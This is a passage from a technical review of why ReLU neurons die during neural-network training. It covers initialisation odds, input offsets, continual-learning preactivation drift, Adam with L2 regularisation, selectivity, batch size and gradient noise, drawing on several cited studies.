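Here $\delta(x)$ is the rate at which the error on image $x$ changes with the neuron's activation, $\sigma'$ is the slope of the ReLU (1 for positive $z$, 0 for negative $z$), and $x_j$ is the neuron's $j$-th input. If $z$ is negative on every image, every term contains a factor of zero, so the total is zero however large the errors are. The bias has the same formula with 1 in place of $x_j$, so it stops changing too. The outgoing weights also stop changing, because the gradient of each is proportional to the neuron's activation, which is also zero.

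Weights can move without a gradient from the error. Many training recipes use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. If it shrinks the weights and the bias by the same factor, $z$ keeps its sign and the neuron stays dead. If it applies only to the weights and the bias is positive, $z$ will eventually rise above zero on some image. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can also keep a neuron's weights moving briefly after its gradient vanishes.

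Changes in earlier layers are probably a more important way back. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, split the change in a neuron's average sum $m$ over one training step into three parts:

$$\Delta m = \Delta w \cdot \mu + w' \cdot \Delta\mu + \Delta b,$$

where $\mu$ is the average input to the layer and $w'$ the weights after the step. For a dead neuron $\Delta w$ and $\Delta b$ are zero, which leaves the middle term. The other neurons in its layer still pass gradients back, so the earlier layers keep changing, and their new outputs may lift $z$ above zero on some image. The neuron then starts learning again. A neuron in the first hidden layer cannot recover this way, because its inputs are the pixels. Nor can a neuron in a layer that is entirely dead, unless a residual connection carries gradients around it.

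Nakatsuka and Kubo also tested directly whether the missing slope stops learning. They trained a ReLU network on a series of small CIFAR-100 tasks until it learned new ones poorly. In the gradient calculation, they then replaced only the slopes of its second hidden layer with slopes from early in training, leaving its current activations and predictions unchanged. Accuracy during the next task rose from 40.4% to 61.7%. The reverse swap, which gave late slopes to the early network, lowered accuracy by 6.0 points. Each effect had the same direction in all ten repetitions.

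Evidence on revival is less direct. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) trained networks to play Atari games and counted the neurons that fired on at least 1% of a fixed set of screens. When the convolutional layers were trained, the number of neurons meeting this threshold in the 64-neuron layer after them fell to 15 to 23 early on, then recovered to 63 or 64 in Pong and 43 to 55 in Breakout. When the convolutional layers were frozen, only 3 to 6 neurons met the threshold at the end in Pong. These results are consistent with changes in earlier layers reviving dead neurons, but Norton did not test the cause. Neurons below the threshold may also have fired on a few screens, and so may never have lost their gradient completely.

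### Silence before training

Networks start from random weights, usually drawn so that positive and negative values are equally likely. From the second hidden layer on, a ReLU network's inputs are never negative. A neuron whose weights and bias are all negative is therefore silent whatever the image. With $n$ inputs and a bias, the chance of that is

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}},$$

which is 1/16 for three inputs and about $3 \times 10^{-20}$ for 64.

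All-negative parameters are sufficient for silence but not always necessary. Brownlowe, Cornwell and colleagues (2024), in *Stably Unactivated Neurons in ReLU Neural Networks*, worked out the exact probability for the second hidden layer of a fully connected network. If the first hidden layer has $n_1$ neurons and the network has at least that many inputs, the probability is exactly $1/2^{n_1+1}$. If the first layer has one neuron more than the number of inputs $n_0$, it is

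$$\frac{2^{n_0}+1}{4^{\,n_0+1}}.$$

For one input and two first-layer neurons, this probability is 3/16, of which all-negative parameters account for 1/8. The extra cases arise because the first layer cannot produce every combination of non-negative outputs, so a neuron with some positive parameters can still be negative on all the combinations that occur. Brownlowe and colleagues conjecture that, however wide the first layer becomes, the probability stays above a constant divided by $4^{n_0}$. They also show that the probability is strictly higher in later layers than in an otherwise matching second layer. With thousands of pixels as inputs, all these probabilities are tiny.

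Brownlowe and colleagues note that far more neurons are silent in experiments than the all-negative formula predicts. One likely reason is that their theorems count a neuron as silent only if it is silent on every possible input, while experiments check only real ones. For any single input, a neuron with symmetric random parameters is silent with probability one half. For two inputs $\theta$ degrees apart, with Gaussian weights and no bias, the probability that it is silent on both is $1/2 - \theta/360$, which is 25% at a right angle and 47% at 10 degrees. If all the inputs to a layer point in nearly the same direction, almost half its neurons can be silent on all of them before training begins, even in a very wide layer.

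### Whole networks that start dead

If every neuron in some layer is dead, no gradient reaches the layers before it, and in a plain network nothing downstream depends on the image any more. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* gives limits on how often a random network avoids this. For a fully connected network with $k$ layers of $n$ neurons each and $n$ inputs, the probability $P$ that it starts alive satisfies

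$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^k \;\le\; P \;\le\; \left(1-2^{-n^2-n}\right)^{k-1}.$$

The lower bound comes from considering a single input. Each neuron is silent on it with probability one half, so all $n$ neurons in a layer are silent with probability $2^{-n}$. A network that responds to one input is alive, so $P$ is at least the probability that this input activates some neuron in each of the $k$ layers. The upper bound comes from considering only the most extreme failure, a layer in which none of the $n^2+n$ weights and biases is positive. Such a layer is silent on any non-negative input.

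Depth lowers both bounds and width raises them. With 50 layers of 4 neurons, the lower bound is 4% and the upper bound is above 99.99%. With 50 layers of 10 neurons, the lower bound is already 95%. The width needed to keep the lower bound at a chosen value $p$ is

$$n = -\log_2\!\left(1-p^{1/k}\right),$$

which grows very slowly with depth. A 90% chance of starting alive takes 10 neurons per layer at 100 layers and 14 at 1,000.

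The paper's simulations ran 1,024 random points through random networks up to 256 layers deep and 15 neurons wide. The measured probability always lay between the two bounds and approached the lower one as networks got deeper. Deep random layers map different inputs to similar outputs, so the signals from those inputs tend to either all get through or all die out.

The lower bound also applies to convolutional networks, where $n$ is the number of channels. VGG-16 has 15 hidden layers, each with at least 64 neurons, so its chance of starting dead is below $10^{-18}$. Very narrow, very deep networks are at risk of dying entirely, but whole-network death cannot explain the quiet layers of published classifiers.

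Batch normalisation and residual connections both reduce the danger. Batch normalisation centres each neuron's sums on zero across a batch, so at least one sum is positive unless all are zero. In the paper's simulations, this kept networks alive but did not increase the share of inputs that survived to the last layer. The guarantee does not hold throughout training, because batch normalisation also adds a learned shift that can become negative enough to silence the neuron. A residual connection carries the signal past a dead layer, although individual neurons remain just as likely to die.

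The paper also proposes a simple repair before training. If a layer silences more than half of the inputs that survived the earlier layers, the repair flips the sign of all that layer's weights and biases. At least $1/2^k$ of the inputs then get through all $k$ layers, and in simulations the share was much higher.

### Slow learning in quiet neurons

A neuron that fires on a few images still has a gradient, but it learns only from those images. Douglas and Yu worked out how much this slows it down. In their model, a single ReLU neuron with $L$ weights and a bias learns to match a target that depends linearly on its inputs. The inputs are Gaussian, independent of one another and equally variable. The neuron's remaining error can be divided into $L+1$ independent components. Near the solution, all but three of these shrink on average by the factor

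$$1 - \eta\,\Pr[y>0]$$

at each step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pr[y>0]$ the firing rate.

With $\eta = 0.01$, such an error component halves in about 138 steps if the neuron fires half the time, and in about 1,386 steps if it fires 5% of the time. At a firing rate of zero, the factor is 1 and the component does not change, which matches the zero-gradient result. Increasing the step size generally does not help, because some other error components respond more strongly to each step and would become unstable.

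Douglas and Yu checked the formula by simulating a neuron at seven firing rates between 0.8 and 0.05 and averaging its weight error over 1,000 runs. The simplified learning rule they had analysed matched the prediction closely. The ordinary rule behaved much the same near the solution but was slower at first when the firing rate was low. In this model the target determines how often the neuron should fire, so the result explains why quiet neurons change slowly but not how they became quiet. The result also assumes plain gradient steps. Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients, could offset part of the slowdown.

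They also measured average firing rates in four networks trained on CIFAR-10, training each one ten times. VGG-9 is a smaller version of VGG-16, with seven convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 are small residual networks in which only some layers receive a skip (residual) connection. They plotted the average for every layer but give a number in the text for only one.

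| Network | Firing rate across layers at the end of training |
|---|---|
| VGG-9 | Falls from input to output; below 0.5 in every layer |
| VGG-16 | Lowest near the middle, at about 0.204 in layer 8 |
| ResNet-20 | Falls with depth within each group of layers; higher with skip connections than without |
| ResNet-32 | The same pattern as ResNet-20 |

In VGG-9 the firing rates also fell during training in every layer. In VGG-16 the rates in some of the layers after the eighth dipped partway through training and then rose again. The VGG-16 result differs from Hu and colleagues' ImageNet figures, in which the eighth layer fires at 35% of positions and the thirteenth at 7%. Douglas and Yu used much smaller pictures, ten classes instead of 1,000, and batch normalisation, any of which could explain the difference. The same design can evidently have its quietest layer in the middle or near the end,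 depending on how it is trained.

These networks only partly show the predicted slowness. In VGG-9, firing rates settled later in layers 5, 6 and 7 than in the other layers, and in the residual networks the quieter layers without skip connections also settled later. In VGG-16, layer 8 was the slowest during the first 150 passes through the data, but several later layers were also slow even though they ended with higher firing rates. A layer's average firing rate is a loose stand-in for the weight errors in the model, so neither the agreement nor the exceptions are strong evidence.

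### Inputs far from zero

Norton's explanation starts from the inputs to a layer. If they lie far from zero compared with how much they vary, most neurons will be either on for every image or off for every image. Norton measures this with a ratio called the offset:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)}},$$

the distance of the average input from zero divided by the overall spread of the inputs. Each neuron draws a flat boundary through the space of inputs and is active on one side of it. When the inputs are scattered around zero, a random boundary usually cuts through them. When they form a tight cluster far away, it usually misses the cluster. This is the two-input calculation above extended to a whole dataset. Norton credits the argument to earlier work by Simon, Adams and Zou on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a language model's activations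 as combinations of a few learned items.

ReLU layers create some offset of their own. Their outputs are never negative, so the average output is positive even when the average input is zero. Norton subtracted the average screen from game images before passing them through random convolutional layers, and the outputs still had offsets of about 0.7 to 1.1.

The tests on image classifiers used small networks with fixed, random convolutional layers followed by a trained hidden layer. Adding a constant of 2.0 to every convolutional bias raised the median offset from 1.08 to 3.27, and the number of live neurons fell from 58 to 19 out of 64. Accuracy on these synthetic images still rose, from 92.8% to 96.4%. With 256 hidden neurons and the same added constant, subtracting the convolutional layers' average output over the training set raised the number of live neurons from 10 to 195. A separate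 set of runs applied layer normalisation just before the ReLU, rescaling each image's sums to average zero across the layer, and the number of live neurons rose from 7 to 250.

Only 10 of the layer's 256 neurons are live, so 96% are dead, and most of that loss must have happened during training. Flipping the signs of a neuron's weights and bias turns its negative sums positive, so a neuron and its mirror image cannot both be silent on the same images. Symmetric random initialisation makes the two equally likely, so on average no more than half of a layer can start dead.

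Norton explains the later deaths in terms of step size. Under Adam, one step changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate. If the changes line up with the inputs, the neuron's sum moves by about the learning rate times the number of inputs. When the inputs have a large shared component, the sum moves in the same direction on every image, so one step can push it below zero on all of them.

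This predicts that neurons with more inputs are at greater risk. In Breakout networks with frozen convolutional layers, the layer with 3,136 inputs per neuron lost 75% of its neurons, and the next layer, with 64 inputs per neuron, lost 27%. Shvetsov and colleagues' analysis could also explain this result. In it, earlier ReLU layers build up more negative weights, so it also predicts greater losses in the first of these two layers. In the image classifiers, Norton measured how far the learning rate had to fall, as the number of inputs grew, to keep the same number of neurons alive. The learning rate was predicted to be inversely proportional to the number of inputs, an exponent of 1. The measured exponent was 1.16 with all the data and 0.92 without the largest layer.

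The evidence for the offset is stronger, but raising the offset in the classifiers also made the inputs larger. This could silence neurons by itself, because larger inputs make each step move the sum further. Only the sparse autoencoder experiments held the overall size constant. In those, the share of dead neurons rose from 0.2% at the natural offset to 22.8% at twice that offset and 99.1% at eight times. At the higher offsets, most of the neurons that died had started alive, and most were dead within 50 steps. Keeping the size constant also made the penalty on activity stronger relative to the varying part of the input. When Norton corrected for this, deaths still rose overall, though not at every step.

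Factors other than the offset also affect how many neurons stay alive. Norton made classification harder while keeping the images and starting weights the same, and in each of 15 pairs of runs, fewer neurons stayed alive on the harder task. This did not hold when the convolutional biases were raised. In another test, with a different kind of output layer, increasing the number of classes from 2 to 32 raised the number of live neurons from 10 to 50 while the offset stayed level.

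### Sums that sink when the task changes

Nakatsuka and Kubo studied networks that learn one task after another without resetting their weights. They attribute neuron death to a repeated downward push on the preactivation (the sum $z$). As the network learns a task, each neuron develops positive outgoing weights to the classes on which it fires. When the labels change, the network still assigns high probability to its old answers. Lowering the activations that support those answers reduces the error, so the gradient pushes them down.

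Under simplifying assumptions, including random labels and confident correct answers on the old task, the average downward push on neuron $i$ is

$$S_i = \kappa\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\sum_n K_n\,\sigma'(z_{in})\,\sigma(z_{in}).$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $\kappa$ measures how closely the outgoing weights match the old task, and $K_n = \mu \cdot x_n + 1$. For ReLU, the product $\sigma'(z)\,\sigma(z)$ is $\max(0,z)$, which is never negative. If the layer's inputs are also non-negative, every $K_n$ is at least 1. The push is then downward for any neuron that fires at all, and no term opposes it.

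Nakatsuka and Kubo compared the formula with small networks trained on relabelled MNIST digits, using five activation functions. In the first 200 updates after a switch, between 82% and 100% of live neurons sank. The formula predicted the right direction for at least 90% of neurons with every activation function except leaky ReLU, but it accounted for only 13% to 60% of the size of the push. Much of the rest came from changes in the features, which the simplified model holds fixed.

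In the three-part equation for $\Delta m$, the push reaches a neuron's average sum through its weights, in proportion to $\mu$, and through its bias. Subtracting the average input makes $\mu$ zero, which blocks the route through the weights. Nakatsuka and Kubo tested the effect of this subtraction in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained to memorise a series of random labels for the same 1,200 CIFAR-10 pictures. The table gives medians over ten repetitions.

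| Averages subtracted | First layer dead after task 1 | Second layer dead after task 50 | Accuracy, tasks 31–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 100% | 11.3% |
| Hidden-layer outputs only | 93.5% | 99% | 11.3% |
| Pixels only | 0% | 100% | 11.3% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 98.7% |

As predicted, the layer whose inputs were not centred died. When only the hidden outputs were centred, the second layer also went silent, presumably because the dead first layer passed it almost no signal.

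The first-layer figures also fit Norton's explanation, perhaps better. In the unmodified network, 98.5% of first-layer neurons were dead at the end of the first task, before any labels had changed, so the push at a task switch cannot have caused those deaths. Raw pixel values are non-negative and have a large shared average, and subtracting that average prevented the deaths entirely. The two papers' explanations overlap here, because $\Delta w \cdot \mu$ is large for inputs with a large offset.

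The biases became important over longer sequences of tasks. With both averages subtracted, accuracy fell to 63.0% by tasks 181–200, but it was 99.0% when Nakatsuka and Kubo also held the hidden biases near zero. In a convolutional network with four hidden layers, subtracting averages again did not prevent the biases from falling, and in one set of runs 77% to 88% of the neurons in each layer died.

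With real labels the effects were smaller and less regular. Over a series of 500 two-class ImageNet tasks, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 54.9%, and 90% of the last hidden layer was dead by the end. Subtracting averages prevented the decline, even with no control of the biases. At a tenth of the learning rate, 48.6% of the layer still died, but the network kept its ability to learn. In a fully connected network on CIFAR-100 tasks, blocking both routes made accuracy 6 to 12 points worse than leaving the network alone. Blocking them also did not explain the losses in networks with batch normalisation. All these comparisons used the Adam optimiser.

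### Which layers are at risk

Both 2026 studies apply only in part to a classifier trained once on a fixed set of labels. Its labels never switch, so the push that Nakatsuka and Kubo describe has no obvious reason to recur. Its early layers also learn, whereas those in Norton's classifiers were frozen. In Norton's game-playing networks, trainable convolutional layers reduced their offset from between 24 and 34 to about 0.4 in Pong, and the next layer kept nearly all its neurons active.

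The explanations also place the risk in different layers. Death at initialisation is a risk in narrow layers, and a greater one in later layers than in the second. In Norton's account, the layer at risk is the first trained layer after a frozen front end, especially if its neurons have many inputs. In Nakatsuka and Kubo's account, any layer is at risk if its inputs have a large average or its biases can fall. In their convolutional network with leaky ReLU, the last hidden layer declined at each task switch but recovered during the task, and the lasting decline built up in the layers before it.

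None of these explanations reproduces how the share of zeros varies across the layers of VGG-16 on ImageNet. FC6 has 25,088 inputs per neuron and FC7 has 4,096, yet their shares of zeros are almost the same, at 75% and 74%. The last five convolutional layers all have 4,608 inputs per neuron, but their shares range from 71% to 93%. VGG-16's designers trained it with momentum instead of Adam, so Norton's limit on the step size does not strictly apply. More importantly, most of its quiet neurons still fire on some images, while the mathematics here mainly concerns neurons that fire on none. Training experiments support a different explanation, which addresses the late layers more directly. In this account, regularisation and growing selectivity for particular classes make neurons quiet.

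## Training experiments on how many neurons die and in which layers

If regularisation kills neurons, a network trained without it should have almost no dead ones, and stronger regularisation should produce more. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) tested this in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* by training a small image classifier many times with different training choices and counting the dead neurons in each finished network.

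Their classifier has seven convolutional layers, C1 to C7, with 64, 128, 128, 256, 256, 512 and 512 neurons, and then two fully connected layers. Batch normalisation and a ReLU follow each convolution. Batch normalisation first rescales a neuron's sums to values $\hat{x}$ with mean zero and variance one, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$:

$$y = \gamma\,\hat{x} + \beta.$$

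If $\gamma$ shrinks almost to zero, the neuron outputs nearly the same number, $\max(0, \beta)$, whatever the image.

Mehta and colleagues counted inactive neurons in two ways. Under the activation rule, a neuron is inactive if its largest output over all positions and all training images is no more than $10^{-12}$. Under the scale rule, it is inactive if $|\gamma|$ is below $10^{-3}$. The two counts usually agree to within three percentage points. They can differ because a neuron with a tiny scale and a positive shift outputs a constant instead of zero, so only the scale rule counts it as inactive. With the Adamax optimiser and strong regularisation on CIFAR-10, 90% of neurons were inactive by scale but only 75% by activation.

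To check the scale rule, they zeroed the output of every neuron it had marked and measured the test error again. In 12 of the 16 training set-ups for which they give layer counts, the error did not change. The largest rise was 0.4 points, from 13.1% to 13.5%, in a CIFAR-10 network where the rule had marked 83% of the neurons. This confirms that the rule picks out neurons the classifier does not use, which is not very surprising, since a neuron that outputs zero on every training image is unlikely to do much on similar test images. The check does not show whether neurons that rarely fire matter.

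### Optimisers and regularisation

Mehta and colleagues compared four optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. One was SGD, which takes plain gradient steps, with momentum added. The other three, Adam, Adagrad and Adadelta, are called adaptive because they rescale each weight's step according to its past gradients.

The experiments also compared two ways of keeping weights small. L2 regularisation adds $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient of each weight $\theta$ before the optimiser computes its step. Weight decay multiplies the weight by $1-\lambda$ after the optimiser takes its step. The two have almost the same effect with SGD but not with Adam. The table gives selected results, with dead neurons counted by activation and averaged over three runs.

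| Optimiser | Regularisation | CIFAR-10 dead | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 dead | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | 0% | 11.3% | 0% | 40.1% |
| SGD | L2, 0.0001 | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| SGD | L2, 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% | 23% | 47.1% |
| SGD | weight decay, 0.001 | 27% | 21.6% | 23% | 47.6% |
| Adam | none | 3% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam | L2, 0.0001 | 71% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
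| Adam | L2, 0.001 | 85% | 13.1% | 77% | 39.0% |
| Adam | weight decay, 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| Adagrad | L2, 0.01 | 65% | 11.2% | 59% | 37.2% |
| Adadelta | L2, 0.0001 | 1% | 10.2% | 1% | 35.9% |
| Adadelta | L2, 0.0005 | 82% | 13.6% | 61% | 39.1% |

Without regularisation, almost no neurons died. The only exception was Adam on CIFAR-10, where 3% were dead by activation and none by scale. With every optimiser, more regularisation generally meant more dead neurons.

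The share of dead neurons is a poor predictor of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the lowest error from training with Adam was 10.5%, in a network with 71% of its neurons dead. Training with SGD and L2 regularization of 0.00001 gave the same error with no dead neurons.

SGD produced dead neurons only when the regularisation was strong enough to damage the classifier, whereas Adam produced them even at its best settings. Adadelta's best networks had almost none, but doubling the L2 regularisation from 0.0001 to 0.0002 left 40% of neurons dead on CIFAR-10 and raised the error by about one percentage point. Adaptive optimisers can therefore, but don't always, kill many neurons without much loss of accuracy.

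### Where the dead neurons are

The layer counts use the scale rule. Each figure is the percentage of that layer's neurons that are inactive.

| Data and recipe | Test error | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 | C7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Adam, L2 0.0001 | 36.6% | 41 | 20 | 9 | 33 | 34 | 67 | 55 |
| CIFAR-100, Adam, L2 0.001 | 39.0% | 56 | 47 | 43 | 68 | 72 | 91 | 85 |
| CIFAR-100, Adam, weight decay 0.0001 | 36.2% | 38 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
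| CIFAR-100, SGD, L2 0.001 | 47.1% | 82 | 41 | 33 | 29 | 33 | 6 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100, SGD, L2 0.0005 | 42.1% | 64 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam, L2 0.0001 | 10.5% | 44 | 22 | 6 | 45 | 54 | 96 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam, weight decay 0.0001 | 11.2% | 45 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 51 | 78 |
| CIFAR-10, SGD, L2 0.001 | 21.8% | 86 | 61 | 53 | 46 | 65 | 4 | 0 |

With Adam and L2 regularisation of 0.0001 on CIFAR-100, the share of dead neurons falls from 41% in C1 to 9% in C3 and then climbs to 67% in C6. With SGD and L2 of 0.001, the share is instead highest in C1, at 82%, and lowest in C6, at 6%.

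The SGD profile comes from a poor classifier, which weakens the comparison. Its error is 47.1%, against 37.4% for SGD with a tenth of the L2 penalty, but Mehta and colleagues couldn't use the better network's profile because it has no dead neurons. Still, the difference in the late layers is too large to be explained by the classifier's poor accuracy. With an L2 penalty of 0.001 for both optimisers, 91% of the neurons in C6 are dead under Adam and 6% under SGD, although the same $\lambda$ may not have the same effective strength in both.

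The layers also differ in width, so similar percentages can represent very different numbers of neurons. In the Adam network with L2 of 0.0001, the 41% of neurons that are dead in C1 amount to only 26. C6 and C7, the last two convolutional layers, together contain more than 600 dead neurons, nearly three quarters of the total. A count over the whole network therefore mostly reflects those two layers.

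Under Adam, replacing L2 regularisation with weight decay of 0.0001 almost eliminates neuron deaths in the late layers on CIFAR-100, with nearly the same test error. On CIFAR-10 it reduces these deaths, but 78% of the neurons in C7 still die. The number of late-layer deaths under Adam therefore depends partly on the form of regularisation and partly on the task.

### The selectivity hypothesis

Mehta and colleagues explain the late deaths by the way regularisation treats selective neurons, which respond to only a few images. The argument starts from batch normalisation. With a positive scale, a neuron fires, and receives a gradient from the error, only where

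$$\hat{x} > -\beta/\gamma.$$

A negative shift raises this threshold above the neuron's average. For example, if $\hat{x}$ has a bell-shaped distribution and the threshold is 2, the neuron fires at about 2% of positions.

The regulariser shrinks a neuron's weights at every step, and a neuron that rarely fires gets few gradients to keep those weights useful. If the shrinking outpaces the learning, the scale falls towards zero and the neuron dies. A neuron that fires on most images survives because it regularly gets gradients that counteract the regulariser.

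The regulariser keeps acting on dead neurons in other networks. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks on toy problems and found that, under weight decay, the amplitudes of neurons inactive on every training input shrank towards zero. These neurons were already dead, so the result supports only the last step of the argument.

Adam with L2 speeds up the process because Adam divides each step by the recent typical size of the gradient. When the error contributes almost no gradient, the L2 term $\lambda\theta$ is nearly all that is left, and Adam divides it by roughly its own size. The weight then moves towards zero by about the full learning rate at each step, however small $\lambda$ is. At Mehta and colleagues' learning rate of 0.001, a scale that starts at 1 and gets no gradient from the error reaches zero in about 1,000 steps, less than one pass through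 the training images. With weight decay of 0.0001, the same scale takes about 69,000 steps to fall to 0.001. SGD with L2 of 0.0001 takes about as long at their learning rate and momentum.

They confirmed the difference with a simulated weight that received very small random gradients. Adam with L2 shrank it faster than Adam with weight decay or SGD with L2, even at smaller values of $\lambda$.

Training with AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, is a better test because it involves whole networks. AMSGrad divides by a number based on the largest past gradients, so that number does not shrink when a neuron becomes inactive. With L2 regularization of 0.0001 on CIFAR-100, 13% of neurons were inactive by scale, compared with 47% under Adam, and the test error was one percentage point lower at 35.6%. The first four layers had no inactive neurons, while 1% were inactive in C5, 25% in C6 and 23% in C7.

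### Evidence that late neurons are selective

To measure selectivity, Mehta and colleagues divided each neuron's largest output on each training image by its largest output on any training image. They defined a neuron's universality as the share of images on which this ratio exceeded 0.001, and its selectivity as one minus its universality. The measure does not use class labels, so a selective neuron need not correspond to a class.

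At a low L2 of 0.00001, which killed few neurons, Adam produced visibly more selective neurons in C6 than SGD did. The learned shifts in that layer were all negative with Adam but a mix of positive and negative with SGD. Raising L2 to 0.0001 made 64% of the neurons in that same layer inactive under Adam, but barely changed the selectivity of the neurons trained with SGD.

These comparisons cover whole layers in separately trained networks and do not track individual neurons, so they cannot show whether the selective neurons are the ones that die. In a workshop summary, *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2019) mainly hypothesise that selective neurons receive disproportionate regularisation. Their secondary hypothesis is that Adam learns more selective neurons than SGD, which they say needs further study. The main hypothesis could be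 true even if the secondary one is false.

The hypothesis explains C1 less well. Both Adam and SGD left many of its neurons dead, and there is no obvious reason why neurons that detect simple colours and edges should be selective. The first layer may not need all 64 of its neurons, but redundancy alone cannot explain the deaths, because AMSGrad left every neuron in C1 active.

Three further experiments count against the idea that neurons die mainly by accident, when an unlucky step leaves them without a gradient:

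- Leaky ReLU passes a small gradient for negative sums, so it should rescue such neurons. With a slope of 0.01 for negative sums, it lowered the share of inactive neurons on CIFAR-100 only from 47% to 41%. With a slope of 0.1, the share was 43%.
- Learning the scales $\gamma$ ten times more slowly lowered the share to 33%, and the test error fell from 36.6% to 35.0%.
- Starting every shift $\beta$ at 1 instead of 0, which makes neurons fire more often at first, raised the share to 53%.

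The first two results fit an explanation based on shrinking scales. The third does not obviously follow from either explanation. Leaky neurons count as inactive here only under the scale rule.

### Harder tasks

Mehta and colleagues expected fewer neurons to die on harder tasks, because selective neurons should be rarer when a network has to use most of its capacity. With Adam and L2 of 0.0001, the share of inactive neurons in the seven-layer network was 70% on CIFAR-10, 47% on CIFAR-100 and 0.2% on ImageNet. VGG-16 showed a similar decline, from 86% on CIFAR-10 to 76% on CIFAR-100, 61% on TinyImageNet (a version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small images) and 7% on ImageNet.

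The training recipe changes along this series as well as the difficulty. The ImageNet networks had a base learning rate ten times lower and trained for far fewer epochs, which may account for some of the fall. The trend in the seven-layer network is also not entirely regular. About the same share of its neurons was inactive on TinyImageNet (48%) as on CIFAR-100, although TinyImageNet has twice as many classes.

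Mehta and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment that kept the classes fixed. They rendered about 50,000 greyscale images of objects from 30 classes, then made a second set with the same objects against cluttered backgrounds from Cubist paintings. The network lost 70% of its neurons on the plain images and 57% on the cluttered ones. This supports the prediction, although clutter changes the pixel statistics as well as the difficulty.

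In Norton's image classifiers, difficulty had no consistent effect on the number of live neurons. The convolutional layers were frozen, so the trained layer could not change the features it received. Difficulty may have a different effect when the convolutional layers are also trained.

### Width and batch size

Narrower networks lost a smaller share of their neurons. Mehta and colleagues halved the width of every convolutional layer except the first, then tested a version with 32 neurons in C1 and a quarter of the original width elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, the share of inactive neurons fell from 70% in the original network to 51% in the half-width version and 23% in the narrowest. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 46% to 10% and then to zero. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where wider versions lost a larger share of their neurons but still had more live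 neurons in total.

A very small network may have no dead neurons at all. Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, trained networks with one hidden layer to tell two handwritten digits apart. Kumar checked a network with 12 hidden neurons on 0 and 1, one with 16 on 3 and 8, and one with 24 on 4 and 9. Every neuron fired on at least one validation image, both before and after Kumar removed the 95% of weights closest to zero.

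Kumar infers from this that the essential connections are spread across the whole hidden layer. The counts don't fully support that, because a neuron that fires even once isn't counted as dead. After pruning, a positive bias could also keep a neuron active even if it has lost all its incoming weights. The counts fit the width trend, but Kumar used SGD and mentions no regularisation, so Mehta and colleagues' results would predict few deaths anyway.

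Mehta and colleagues found that larger batches (the sets of images from which the optimiser computes each step) also reduced the number of neurons that died. They varied the batch size while keeping the number of steps fixed, using Adam with an L2 penalty of 0.0001.

| Batch size | CIFAR-10 inactive | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 inactive | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 11.1% | 57% | 35.2% |
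| 40 | 70% | 10.5% | 46% | 36.6% |
| 80 | 66% | 10.1% | 35% | 41.1% |
| 160 | 61% | 10.6% | 29% | 44.3% |

The selectivity hypothesis offers an explanation. A neuron that fires on one image in 10,000 gets a gradient about once every 250 steps with a batch of 40, and about once every 63 steps with a batch of 160. With the settings in these experiments, Adam's running estimate of gradient size covers roughly the last 100 steps. With the smaller batch, one gradient's contribution to that estimate has mostly decayed before the next gradient arrives, and the regulariser dominates the neuron's updates in between.

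On CIFAR-100, the networks with fewer dead neurons did worse on test images. They also fitted the training images more closely, after training on more of them in the same number of steps. This looks like overfitting, and these results don't show that the additional live neurons caused it.

### Noise as another cause of death

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues also found that more neurons died with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger regularisation, and with Adam than with SGD. They attribute much of this to gradient noise. Gradients from small batches fluctuate, which pushes a neuron's weights around at random. If a push silences the neuron, both the gradient and its noise stop, so the neuron tends to stay silent.

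Their simplest model reduces the neuron to one number that starts at $w_0 > 0$, wanders at random, and stops for good when it reaches zero. The probability that it is still moving after time $t$, with learning rate $\eta$, is

$$P = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{w_0}{\sqrt{2\eta t}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. Survival is less likely if the neuron starts close to zero, the learning rate is high or training is long. With unlimited time, every neuron dies.

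Real networks do not lose every neuron. When Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number of dead neurons jumped early in training, fluctuated and then levelled off. They suggest that it levelled off because a network that fits its training images has almost no gradient left, and therefore almost no noise.

They tested the idea in a small fully connected network trained on 10,000 MNIST images. Updates using only batch noise (the batch gradient minus the average gradient) killed about as many neurons as ordinary SGD. Gaussian noise applied to every neuron killed far fewer, because it could also revive dead ones. Gaussian noise applied only to live neurons killed many more. The noise-only updates included no regularisation, so a network can lose neurons without it, although Mehta and colleagues' networks almost never did.

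Few dead neurons revived in the ResNet-18 experiments. With Adam, over 99% of the neurons that had died at some point were dead at the end of training, compared with about 75% with SGD and momentum. In the SGD runs, neurons revived mostly when the learning rate dropped, and most of them soon died again.

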